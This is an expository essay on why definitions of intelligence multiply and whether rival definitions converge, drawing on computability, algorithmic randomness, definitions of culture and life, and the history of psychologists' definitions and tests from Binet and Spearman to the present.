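# Why definitions of intelligence multiply, and whether alignment concepts are doing the same

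## How to tell whether rival definitions are converging

There is no standard definition of intelligence, the usual name for whatever makes some people, animals and machines better than others at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have been proposing definitions since they built the first mental tests more than a century ago. AI researchers later added their own, often thinking of machines that share no body, senses or language with humans. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and concluded that many of them express one idea in different words. Their paper opens with a remark by the psychologist R. J. Sternberg that there seem to be almost as many definitions as experts, which gives the opposite impression.

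Definitions may also be multiplying in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Writers in the field have offered many accounts of goal-directedness (how far a goal organizes a system's behavior or inner workings) and of corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction or shutdown).

Counting definitions doesn't show whether they are converging, because seventy definitions could come from people describing the same thing or from people talking past each other. In the bad case, which this report calls definitional churn, people keep proposing new definitions of a concept, but nobody uses them to replace or refine the earlier ones, or tests the new against the old. In the good case, rival definitions converge, meaning that they come to agree in the features they name or in how they rank cases, or that somebody proves them equivalent.

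### Words, measurements and formulas

Some of the confusion comes from comparing definitions of different kinds. A verbal definition uses ordinary words, like the psychologist W. F. Dearborn's "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Verbal definitions are easy to agree with, partly because words like "profit" and "experience" need about as much interpreting as "intelligence" does. An operational definition equates the concept with the result of a stated measurement. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring famously defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. A formal definition uses mathematics to assign a value, or a yes or no, to every case in a stated class.

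Unlike a definition, a test is a procedure that produces a score, and people can use it for decades without claiming that the score is what the concept means. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that most psychologists accept that IQ tests reliably measure something important, and that the open question is whether that something is intelligence. That question doesn't arise for Boring, who defined intelligence as what the tests measure. Suppose a coaching company finds a trick that adds fifteen points to everyone's score. Somebody who treats the test only as a test will say that the trick spoiled it, while somebody who takes it as the definition has to say that the company made its customers more intelligent.

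### Five signs of convergence

1. Shared features. The definitions name the same properties. This is cheap to check and rather weak, since people borrow each other's vocabulary, and a property that every author overlooked will not turn up in the overlap.
2. The same ranking of cases. Given the same systems, the definitions put them in the same order, or sort them into the same yes and no piles.
3. Proofs of equivalence. Somebody shows that two definitions pick out the same things in every possible case. This is the strongest sign, and only formal definitions can show it.
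4. Agreement among measurements. Tests that different people built on different definitions give correlated scores. The catch is that a correlation belongs to a population. Abilities that go together in schoolchildren may come apart in machines.
5. Later work that builds on earlier definitions. Researchers refine the old definition, prove things from it or refute it, and do not simply start again.

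The difference between the first two signs is easy to underrate. This invented example ranks four systems under three definitions of intelligence, with 1 as the most intelligent.

| Definition | Rat | Warehouse robot | Chess program | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at goals across many settings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Capacity to adjust when circumstances change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Success at goals in difficult settings | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

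"Success at goals across many settings" and "capacity to adjust when circumstances change" share almost no words, yet they rank the four systems identically. "Success at goals in difficult settings" differs from the first definition by only a couple of words, but it ranks the chess program first. Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, which is six for four systems. The two definitions with different wordings score (6 − 0)/6 = 1. The two with similar wordings agree only on the three pairs that include the thermostat, so they score (3 − 3)/6 = 0, which means their rankings are uncorrelated.

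Even the perfect score depends on which four systems were compared. A fifth system could be an enormous lookup table with a prepared response for every setting anyone will try. It would succeed everywhere without adjusting to anything, so it would be at the top of one ranking and near the bottom of the other. A proof of equivalence avoids this problem because it also covers the cases nobody thought of.

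### Computability

The concept of a computable function is probably the best example of convergence on record. In the early 1930s, mathematicians had a working sense of what it meant to calculate something mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as one that has finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, can in principle be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. This informal notion was enough to recognize a method but not to prove that none exists. Such proofs mattered because David Hilbert had asked for a procedure to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable, and showing that there is no such procedure requires a definition that covers all procedures.

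An early candidate for a definition of computability was too narrow. *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (Shen, 2020) traces it to a 1925 talk in which Hilbert named two elementary ways of forming functions: substitution, and recursion, which gets a function's value at n + 1 from its value at n. These give addition, then multiplication as repeated addition, then exponentiation, then towers of exponents, and so on. But Wilhelm Ackermann showed that no chain of substitutions and ordinary recursions produces one function covering the whole series, with the position in the series as one of its inputs, even though anyone with enough patience can calculate that function by hand.

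Rózsa Péter later showed that loosening ordinary recursion, for instance by letting a definition call on several earlier values at once, still yields the same class of functions. The class was robust even though it was too small to include every computable function.

In his Princeton lectures of 1934, Kurt Gödel followed a suggestion of Jacques Herbrand and described a wider class, the general recursive functions. A function is general recursive if a system of equations, worked through by fixed rules, yields exactly one value for each input. Gödel wrote long afterwards that at the time he was not at all convinced that this class included every possible recursion. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the general recursive functions are exactly those definable in the lambda calculus, a notation in which all computing consists of substituting expressions into other expressions. In 1936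 Church proposed defining the "effectively calculable" functions as this class. Alan Turing, working independently, published his own definition a few months later, based on a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on an endless tape.

Turing (1937), in *Computability and λ-definability*, tied the three together. The argument goes round a ring:

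- every function definable in the lambda calculus is computable by one of Turing's machines;
- every function computable by such a machine is general recursive;
- every general recursive function is definable in the lambda calculus (a proof of this already existed).

If each class of functions is contained in the next, and the last is contained in the first, they are all the same class. Each containment is proved by showing that one model of computation can simulate another. For example, a Turing machine can carry out the lambda calculus's substitutions, and a recursive function can track a machine's tape and state from step to step once these are encoded as numbers.

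New models kept turning out to be equivalent to the existing ones. In 1936, Emil Post had published a model nearly identical to Turing's, with a worker following directions instead of a machine. Vladimir Uspensky's 1952 thesis described a graph-transforming model devised by his teacher, Andrei Kolmogorov, and proved it equivalent too. The original definition was also revised later. As Shen points out, the 1936 papers dealt only with functions that have a value for every input. Kleene dropped that restriction in 1938, and none of the 1936 papers used today's textbook definition.

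None of these proofs shows that the class matches the informal idea of calculating by rote, which is what the Church–Turing thesis claims. Post objected to Church's presenting this hypothesis as a definition, which he wrote "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Gödel called Church's proposal to use the lambda calculus "thoroughly unsatisfactory". According to Kleene, Turing's formulation convinced him. Turing had asked what a human clerk doing sums can do. The clerk can distinguish finitely many symbols, take in a limited stretch of paper at a glance, be in one of finitely many states of mind, and change one symbol at a time. A Turing machine can do anything that a clerk with those limits can do.

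That seems the right order of importance, given what happened with ordinary recursion. Equivalence proofs show that several people found the same thing. It took an argument about the clerk to show that it was the thing they had been looking for. (The argument has its doubters, and in 1972 Gödel was one of them, suggesting that the number of distinguishable states of mind might grow without limit.)

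### Randomness

Definitions of randomness converged more slowly and less neatly. A fair coin is as likely to give a hundred heads in a row as any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, yet people who see a hundred heads suspect the coin. Ordinary probability theory does not explain this suspicion, and explaining it requires a definition of a random sequence.

Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, begin with Richard von Mises, who in 1919 proposed two axioms for an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. The first is that the proportion of ones must converge to a limit. The second is that the proportion must converge to the same limit in any subsequence selected by a rule that looks only at earlier terms. The sequence 010101… satisfies the first axiom but not the second, because a rule that takes every second term selects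 only ones.

The definition has to limit which rules count. If every rule counts, no interesting sequence passes, because for any sequence some rule selects exactly the places where the zeros fall, even though nobody could know that rule in advance. Abraham Wald showed that restricting the rules to any countable family solves this problem. In 1940, Church chose a natural family by allowing only the computable rules. He was filling a gap in someone else's definition with the theory of computation, which was then a few years old.

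Jean Ville, however, had found a more serious problem. For any countable family of rules, there is a sequence that satisfies both axioms, with a limit of one half, but has at least as many zeros as ones in every initial stretch. Real coins do not behave like that, and a gambler who knew of it could grow rich without ever going into debt. If the zeros' lead grows without limit, she bets a fixed sum on zero every time. If the lead keeps returning to some lowest value, she waits until it is there and bets on zero, because the next term has to be a zero. She doesn't need to know which case she is in, because she can divide her money among strategies for all of them. Ville called such strategies martingales. The game must be fair, meaning that the gambler's capital before each toss is the average of what she would have after a zero and after a one. He proposed to judge sequences by martingales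 instead of selection rules.

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf published the definition that is now central to the field. It calls a sequence random if it passes every statistical test that an algorithm can generate. Without the restriction to algorithms, no sequence would be random, because almost every sequence has the property of differing from a given sequence, and the given sequence fails that test. A test is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. An algorithm lists the opening stretches that put a sequence in each set, and a sequence of fair coin tosses lands in Uᵢ with probability at most 2⁻ⁱ. A sequence fails the test if it lies in all of the sets.

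Meanwhile, in the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proposed that the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, now called its Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can print fifty thousand ones. A program that prints the results of fifty thousand coin tosses will almost certainly have to contain most of the string, so a random string is one that nobody can compress.

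Carrying this over to infinite sequences was harder than it looked, as Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, explain. The obvious move is to ask that the first n bits always have complexity at least n − c, for some constant c. Martin-Löf showed that no sequence whatever meets this demand, because the complexity of every sequence drops to n − log n or below infinitely often. The repair was to count only programs in a code where no valid program is the beginning of another. Write K for complexity measured in that code. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr then proved, independently, that a sequence A is random in Martin-Löf's sense if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

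K(first n bits of A) ≥ n − c.

The proof shows how to turn any compression of a sequence into a test that the sequence fails, and any such test into a machine that compresses the sequence. Schnorr added a third equivalent definition, based on gambling. It counts a sequence as random exactly when no martingale whose values an algorithm can approximate from below makes unlimited money on it. Typical, incompressible and unpredictable sequences are therefore the same sequences, though nobody designed the definitions to agree.

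Schnorr objected to the result because he saw no reason why an algorithm should approximate the gambler's capital only from below and not also from above. He also thought Martin-Löf's definition was too strict, and called the sequences that meet it "hyperrandom". He proposed two notions that were more constructive, computable randomness and what is now called Schnorr randomness, and both admit sequences that Martin-Löf's definition excludes. No theorem can settle this disagreement, because it is about which gamblers or tests ought to count.

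More notions of randomness followed Martin-Löf's. Franklin and Porter report that changing a technical detail of his definition often produces one that isn't equivalent, and they address the complaint that the field is just concocting definitions. They answer that most variants get little attention, and that the ones that last tend to have several equivalent formulations or connections to computability theory or older mathematics. They also grant that the work has moved away from its original purpose of giving probability theory a foundation. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) criticizes the field for this.

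Still, this field has a great many definitions, and they are rarely replaced. Researchers expect to prove how a new definition relates to the existing ones.

### Culture and life

Anthropologists, by contrast, have not converged on a definition of culture. *Culture: A Critical Review of Concepts and Definitions*, published by Alfred Kroeber and Clyde Kluckhohn in 1952, is usually cited as containing 164 definitions, though the total is closer to three hundred if one includes those scattered through footnotes and quotations. Only seven of the 164 date from between 1871, when Edward Tylor gave the first, and 1919. The other 157 date from 1920 to 1950.

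Kroeber and Kluckhohn sorted 164 definitions of culture by emphasis. Some listed the contents of culture, while others stressed inheritance from the past, rules, learning, pattern or origins. The definitions overlapped enough that Kroeber and Kluckhohn could write a formula they thought most social scientists would roughly accept, describing culture in terms of patterns of behavior that people acquire and pass on through symbols. They declined to propose it as a formal 165th definition. But sorting can only find shared features. It doesn't show which definitions would cover a hard case, such as a troop of chimpanzees with its own way of cracking nuts.

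In 2011, Edward Trifonov, a biologist at the University of Haifa, looked for agreement among 123 definitions of life by counting their words and sorting the defining terms by meaning into nine groups. He argued that two of the groups were enough to define life as self-reproduction with variations. The online magazine Txchnologist (2012) quoted him as optimistic because the definitions' writers could probably have reached a consensus if someone could have brought them together across two centuries.

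In *Definition by Means of Indefiniteness*, Zhuravlev (2012) objected that statistics cannot find a feature missing from the sample, and that if 123 attempts to define life have failed, we should suspect that a feature is missing. Many of the definitions also confuse life with the single organism, which needs its own definition. The resulting definition is too broad, since a soap bubble that splits into two smaller bubbles more or less satisfies it.

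Zhuravlev's most damaging objection is that Trifonov counted the words but did not use the counts to choose the key group. Instead, Trifonov chose it for how much it seemed to include, which he did not measure. If this is right, the definition rests on one biologist's judgment and has much less support from the 123 authors than it appears to have.

Even an honest count would have had a problem, because frequencies reflect who writes the definitions, and a count across rival camps measures the size of each camp. *What is life?* observes that people tend to define life by whatever aspect of it they study. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes two main camps, one focused on systems that construct and maintain themselves and the other on Darwinian evolution, and notes that Trifonov's formula covers only evolution.

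Definitions of life share vocabulary and features but rank hard cases differently, much like the definitions in the invented table. NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", includes the standard features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it might include viruses but exclude mules, which are sterile. Parasites are also hard to reconcile with "self-sustaining".

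### Carnap and Gallie on what to expect from a definition

How bad this is depends on what the definition is for. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one for a particular kind of work. An explication can be better or worse, but it cannot be correct in the way a measurement can, because the vague concept has no exact boundary for it to match. Carnap judged explications by four standards. An explication should be similar to the old concept, though it may break with ordinary usage where that is useful, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. It should have exact rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can state many general laws or theorems with it. And it should be as simple as the other three standards allow.

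Computability does well by these standards. Carnap's view also allows us to keep both Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's definitions of randomness, if each supports good theorems, and allows NASA to keep a definition of life that suits the search for life on other planets but doesn't help classify mules. Post would have objected, at least in the case of computability, because he thought there was a fact about the limits of human calculation that a definition could get wrong.

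W. B. Gallie argued in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) that people can dispute some concepts endlessly, with all sides being reasonable. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. People use such concepts to evaluate things, so calling a country a democracy praises it. The achievement being praised has several parts, which people weigh differently, and new circumstances keep changing what it might look like. Each side knows that the others dispute its use of the word. To distinguish these concepts from merely confused ones, Gallie added two conditions. The rivals must all look back to an original exemplar whose achievement they claim to be carrying on, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves that achievement.

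Intelligence fits the first part of this description well. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter say the debate over human intelligence is heated because it concerns how people measure and value one another. It is harder to find an exemplar for intelligence like the historic democracies are for democracy. The only candidate may be human beings in general, and many AI researchers want a definition that does not start from humans.

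## Psychologists' definitions, from the first tests to the present

Psychologists had intelligence tests that worked before they agreed on what the tests measured. The earliest attempts, however, had started from a theory. Francis Galton, who pioneered the study of individual differences in the late nineteenth century, believed that intelligence depended on sharp senses (Minton, 1998). Following Galton, James McKeen Cattell's laboratory at Columbia University tested students on simple tasks, such as telling two weights or two musical pitches apart, and compared the results with their course marks. The average correlation between tests and marks was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The tests also barely correlated with each other (0.09 on average), so it was hard to argue that they all measured the same thing.

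### Binet's test

In Paris, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon needed a way to decide which children belonged in the special schools about to open for children with intellectual disabilities. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, complained that doctors scarcely looked at the child and listened to the parents instead. Parents would hide a disability if they wanted an ordinary school, or might coach the child to fake one if they wanted free board and lodging.

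Binet's answer was a series of short tests of increasing difficulty, which took about twenty minutes. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly later one, the examiner offers a piece of chocolate and a block of wood of the same size, to see whether the child can tell by sight which one is food. Binet wrote that the scale was "not a theoretical work". He compared colleagues who invented tests from theory and never tried them out to a man who colonizes Algeria on a map without taking off his dressing gown. He and Simon had tried many tests at the Salpêtrière hospital and in the primary schools of Paris, and kept the ones that proved useful.

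Binet did offer a definition, though. He called "intelligence" a vague word that could cover nearly everything psychologists study, but he considered judgment fundamental to it, which he also called good sense, initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances. He argued that sharp senses couldn't be essential, because Helen Keller was blind and deaf and very intelligent. Memory couldn't be essential either, because he and Simon were then observing a girl with a severe intellectual disability whose memory was much better than theirs.

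Binet's definition of intelligence as judgment shaped the test only loosely. He tried to design even the memory tasks to tempt a child without judgment into an absurd answer, but he admitted that nobody can test the judgment of a child under two. Sternberg (2022), in *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, defends Binet against the common charge that he had no theory, since he and Simon described three processes behind intelligence: knowing what has to be done, choosing and adjusting a strategy, and criticizing one's own thinking. Still, a task was included in the test because it separated older children from younger ones, so someone who thought that intelligence was something other than judgment could consistently have used the same test.

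Binet also wrote that intellectual qualities can't be laid on top of each other like lengths, so strictly speaking the scale ranks children rather than measuring them. He thought the ranking was good enough for practical purposes.

### Spearman's general factor

A year earlier in England, Charles Spearman had published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, which has shaped the subject ever since. He collected several candidates for intelligence and looked at how they were related, without deciding in advance which one deserved the name. He used examination results, the same results adjusted for age, and teachers' impressions. To measure common sense, he asked the oldest girl in a village class to rank her classmates by how sharp they were out of school, then brought in the second-oldest girl as the first one left, so that the two couldn't confer. He also tested the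 children's hearing, sight and sense of weight.

These are some of the correlations that he found at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow.

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |

Every correlation is positive, so a boy who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Classics correlates most strongly with the other subjects, and music most weakly.

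Suppose that a boy's standing in each subject has two parts, one that comes from a general factor g shared by all the subjects, and one that belongs to that subject alone. Call a subject's correlation with g its loading. If g is the only thing that connects the subjects, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Three subjects then give three equations with three unknowns, and the loading of classics, for example, follows from

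(loading of classics)² = (0.78 × 0.70) / 0.64 = 0.853.

Here 0.78 and 0.70 are the correlations of classics with English and with mathematics, and 0.64 is the correlation between English and mathematics. Replacing mathematics with music gives 0.964, and replacing English with music gives 0.865. The three estimates average 0.894, and the square root of that, 0.95, is the loading for classics. The other three loadings are calculated the same way.

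| | Loading on g | Share of the differences due to g | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.95 | 89% | 11% |
| English | 0.81 | 66% | 34% |
| Mathematics | 0.77 | 59% | 41% |
| Music | 0.65 | 43% | 57% |

Multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces all six correlations to within about 0.03. Four loadings cannot fit every possible set of six correlations, so the close fit is a finding about the boys, not a result guaranteed by the arithmetic.

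Spearman's own method was different, because he first tried to remove errors of measurement. An unreliable test correlates poorly with everything, including a second attempt at the same test. So he divided the correlation between two abilities by the square root of the product of each one's correlation with itself on repeated measurement. To check the idea, he had a man and a woman shoot at a target made of numbered bands. Their hits correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, and 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) is almost exactly 1, which was correct because both had aimed at the same series of numbers. With this correction, classics correlated with general intelligence at 0.99, mathematics at 0.86 and music at 0.70. It also gave a correlation of 1.01 between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination among the village children,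 of whom there were only twenty-four. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the corrected figures were clearly not accurate to two decimal places.

The last column of the table shows what remains unexplained, which is more than half for music. It combines measurement error with abilities specific to each subject. Closely related subjects also share something that g doesn't cover. The ability shared by two Latin exercises correlated at only 0.86 with the ability shared by two French exercises, so Spearman concluded that about a quarter of the shared ability was specific to Latin or French.

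The calculation doesn't show what g is. The correlations would look the same if g were a single ability, several abilities that always develop together, or the benefit of good health and schooling to everything a child does. Spearman didn't address the question in his paper, and hedged by writing of a common "Function (or group of Functions)". He later suggested that g was a kind of mental energy, but according to Sternberg it never became very clear what that meant.

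Binet and Spearman also disagreed about whether sensory ability was central to intelligence. Binet thought measuring the senses would be a waste of time. In Spearman's corrected figures, the ability to tell two similar notes apart had a correlation of 0.94 with general intelligence, higher than French, English or mathematics.

### Fourteen answers in 1921

In 1921, when intelligence testing was already an industry, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they took intelligence to be, and fourteen answered. Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking. Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko list other definitions in *Applied Intelligence*, including the ability to adapt to relatively new situations, the ability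 to learn to adjust to one's environment, and the amount of knowledge a person possesses. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, a few contributors included non-intellectual qualities, such as perseverance.

Some of these definitions differ in more than wording. An elderly scholar who knows an enormous amount but can no longer learn anything new would rank near the top if intelligence is the amount of knowledge possessed, and near the bottom if it is adapting to new situations. Binet had tried to keep acquired knowledge out of his test altogether. If a farmer always knows what to do about crops but is hopeless with abstractions, Thorndike's definition counts the farmer's good responses as intelligence and Terman's doesn't. Thorndike did, however, call the handling of abstractions the "more intellectual variety of intellect".

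Terman also reported an objection to one of the most popular ideas, the German psychologist William Stern's definition of intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. Ernst Meumann had replied that this definition doesn't indicate how much different kinds of adaptation are worth.

Of the two, Thorndike seems to have been less troubled by the lack of a definition. He thought that people sorting human behavior into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in perhaps ninety percent of cases, and that trying to draw the line exactly was probably a waste of time. A great scholar's success, for example, might owe something to eye muscles that make reading easy. Thorndike cared about how well a score predicted something else. A twelve-year-old boy's score would predict his book learning rather well, his thinking about machines, crops and merchandise less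 well, and his dealings with people perhaps still less well.

He also thought that the testers, himself included, had overclaimed in saying they had measured a general power that wholly determines a person's ability at every kind of intellectual task. That idea, he wrote, was flatly contrary to everything known about the organization of intellect. So seventeen years after Spearman's paper, experts disagreed about the general factor as well as the definition of intelligence.

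Sternberg and colleagues point out that several of the answers share the themes of learning from experience and adapting to the environment, and many of the contributors would probably have accepted something like Stern's definition. Meumann's objection to Stern applies equally to these shared themes.

### Boring's definition by test

The American army tested its recruits during the First World War, and the public later learned, with some alarm, that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the testers' claims in a series of articles in *The New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) warned that a test score differs greatly from a reading on a ruler or scales, despite looking like one, because people had learned to isolate length and weight in any object but had not learned to isolate intelligence.

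The following year, the same magazine published Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, which contains the most famous definition of intelligence in psychology, "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring began with what testers had observed. People's scores differ a great deal, people can't change their scores much by trying again, and a second test puts them in roughly the same order as the first. From this he concluded that measurable intelligence has to mean, at the start, the capacity to do well on an intelligence test.

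Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, call Boring's definition "empty and circular". Sternberg and colleagues argue at more length that people designed the tests to measure intelligence, so nobody can then define intelligence as whatever the tests measure. They add that Boring didn't intend the definition only for scientific use, because he proposed it in a popular magazine.

This is a little unfair to Boring. He called the definition narrow, said that it held only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and wished they had chosen a more technical word, since "intelligence" ordinarily means much more. He spent much of the article explaining how little the scores covered. He told readers not to worry about the average mental age of fourteen, because mental age leaves out the skills and knowledge that people accumulate all their lives. He compared intelligence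 to power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that use that power. Some competent army surgeons had scored poorly on the tests, and he took this to mean only that they had needed longer to become competent.

Boring's definition is not quite circular either. It would be if the only way to recognize an intelligence test were to know already what intelligence is. But Boring started with the tests in use and added others that correlated with them. A maze for rats, for example, did not count as an intelligence test until somebody showed that it correlated with the others. The first tests, however, came largely from Binet's sense of what mattered in a schoolchild, so Boring's definition relied on an older, vaguer one that it did not state.

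The more serious complaint is that a new test can look worse because it picks up something important that established tests missed. Test designers usually check a new test against established ones, and such a test will correlate with them less well. Boring expected later observation to extend the definition, but he didn't explain what sort of observation could show that the existing tests had left something out.

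In Haier, Flynn and Sternberg's *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), James Flynn recalls that the psychologist Arthur Jensen rejected the concept of intelligence because experts couldn't agree on it and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn thought this was a mistake and wanted definitions on two levels. He agreed that scientific theories need precisely measured concepts, because without them nobody can check whether IQ scores predict things like school achievement.

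### The same question in 1986

Sixty-five years after the first symposium, Sternberg and Douglas Detterman put the question to two dozen experts. To compare the two sets of answers, Sternberg and Cynthia Berg listed the attributes that contributors had mentioned and counted how many people in each group had mentioned each one. The frequencies for 1921 and 1986 correlated at 0.50.

Adaptation, learning and higher-level thinking such as reasoning and problem solving were prominent both times. The main addition was metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking. Sternberg and Kaufman point out that only the name was new, since Aristotle had already stressed the importance of knowing oneself. Binet had also described something similar, the process of criticizing one's own thoughts.

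A correlation of 0.50 is moderate, and means that an attribute's popularity in 1921 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in its popularity in 1986. Part of the difference between the two years is probably noise. In a group of fourteen, one more person mentioning an attribute raises its frequency by seven percentage points, so even two panels from the same year wouldn't have matched perfectly. The correlation can also overstate agreement, because two people who both mention "adaptation" count as agreeing even if they mean different things by it.

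The variation in definitions within each group is better evidence about convergence. If six decades of research had been narrowing the definitions, the experts of 1986 should have agreed with one another more than those of 1921 did, but their answers were at least as varied.

### Has one definition won since?

In 1994 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and social success in America, and its claims about differences between groups caused a public row. Two attempts to state what researchers agreed on followed the book. Linda Gottfredson wrote one of them, a statement that fifty-two researchers signed. It appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, and the journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly,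 understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience, and that is not merely book learning or skill at taking tests.

In 1996, the American Psychological Association's task force wrote that people differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt to their environment, learn from experience, reason, and overcome obstacles by thinking. The two lists overlap a great deal. But the task force added, in a passage that *Contextualizing Positionality, Intersectionality, and Intelligence in the Anthropocene* quotes, that no conception of intelligence "commands universal assent". As an example, it cited the 1986 symposium, where two dozen experts gave two dozen somewhat different definitions. The task force saw no cause for dismay in this, because research seldom begins with agreed definitions.

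Warne, Golightly and Black (2021), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, think the matter has more or less settled since then. They write that the 1994 definition has "widespread—though not unanimous—agreement" among experts, that most other definitions overlap with it, and that those that don't have failed to catch on.

Other writers give the opposite impression. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) begins with the difficulty of reaching a widely accepted definition, and *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a 2025 review, reports that there is apparently no consensus. Part of the difference is in the standard applied, since most psychologists can agree without all of them agreeing, and a person who has read both lists could reasonably report either. The fifty-two signatures are also weaker evidence than they look, because the signatories endorsed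 a whole statement, much of it about tests, heredity and group differences. A psychologist could sign it without thinking that its definition was the best available.

Warne and colleagues don't use the 1994 definition in their own study either. They wanted to know whether tests of creative thinking measure something different from intelligence tests, so they took intelligence to be the general factor, which they consider much less subjective and ambiguous than any verbal definition. That choice was sensible, because no one could have settled their question with a list that includes "catching on" and "making sense" of things. It also suggests that people can agree on the 1994 definition partly because so little of their work depends on it.

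Sternberg has gone furthest in the other direction. His article "What is intelligence, really? The futile search for a Holy Grail" (2024) considers four explanations for the long failure to find a definition. Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible* (2024) lists them: every theory is wrong, each is right from its own point of view, each describes a different part of the same thing, or there is no such thing to describe. Sternberg prefers the last. He sees intelligence as a summary of how well a person adapts to particular tasks in particular situations, rather than a thing inside the person. He had already argued for this view in *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021).

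One test puts people in nearly the same order as another, which is an obvious objection to the idea that intelligence depends so much on the task and the situation. But most tests are similar situations. Someone sits in a quiet room and answers short questions that have correct answers, often against the clock. On Sternberg's view, scores should be stable across such tests too, and become less stable as the tasks get less like a test. Thorndike expected something similar in 1921, when he ranked book learning, machinery and people by how well a score would predict them. Deciding between a general ability and Sternberg's interaction would require comparing performance on very different tasks, because both would produce stable scores on similar tests.

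The claim that the search is futile is harder to accept, because Sternberg continues the search in the same article. He recommends widening the definition of intelligence to include creative, practical and wisdom-based abilities, and other psychologists can dispute this new definition like any other.

### Tests agree better than definitions

Psychologists' measurements of intelligence increasingly agreed even as their definitions multiplied. The general factor typically accounts for about half the variation in scores on a set of mental tasks. Warne and colleagues report that general factors extracted from different intelligence tests often correlate at 0.95 or higher, even though different people designed the tests and chose different tasks. In 2004, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* described a wide consensus that mental abilities form a hierarchy, with Spearman's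 general intelligence at the top and more specific abilities below it.

Some tests designed to measure other things turn out to measure g. One widely used test of moral reasoning is a moderately good test of verbal intelligence, and in American samples, literacy tests don't seem to measure anything distinct from intelligence.

Agreement on this scale has allowed psychologists to reject some proposals, which rarely happens when definitions are only words. Howard Gardner argued for eight relatively independent intelligences, including musical and interpersonal ones. Independent abilities shouldn't correlate, but abilities often do, so his theory has little modern evidence behind it. J. P. Guilford eventually divided the intellect into 180 separate abilities, and his data seemed to support him. Critics then showed that his statistical method could make random data fit his theory, and could make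 random theories fit his data equally well. Other people could check both theories because they made claims about correlations.

High correlations settle less about what intelligence is. Researchers have tried to explain g by a simpler underlying process. One common task measures how long a person needs to see two lines on a screen to tell which is longer. The results correlate with IQ at about 0.4. The speed of nerve signals in the arm also correlated with IQ at about 0.4 in two studies, but a later attempt to replicate the finding failed. Some researchers have suggested that intelligence and working memory are virtually the same. Sternberg observes that too many measures now correlate with IQ for a significant correlation to single out any one of them as the explanation.

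Some of the remaining disagreement comes from using one word for several things. In 1949 Donald Hebb distinguished a person's innate potential from how the developed brain works, and Philip Vernon later added test scores as a third kind of intelligence. But *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* (2024) describes researchers who measure only fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and report it as general intelligence.

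The correlations also can't show that the tests cover everything that should count as intelligence. Studies collected by Sternberg and Kaufman show that people's ideas of intelligence differ between cultures. Chewa adults in Zambia stress responsibility, cooperation and obedience. The Yoruba value listening and the ability to see every side of an issue. In Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially with other people. Chinese students in one study thought memory for facts was important to intelligence, while Australian students thought it trivial.

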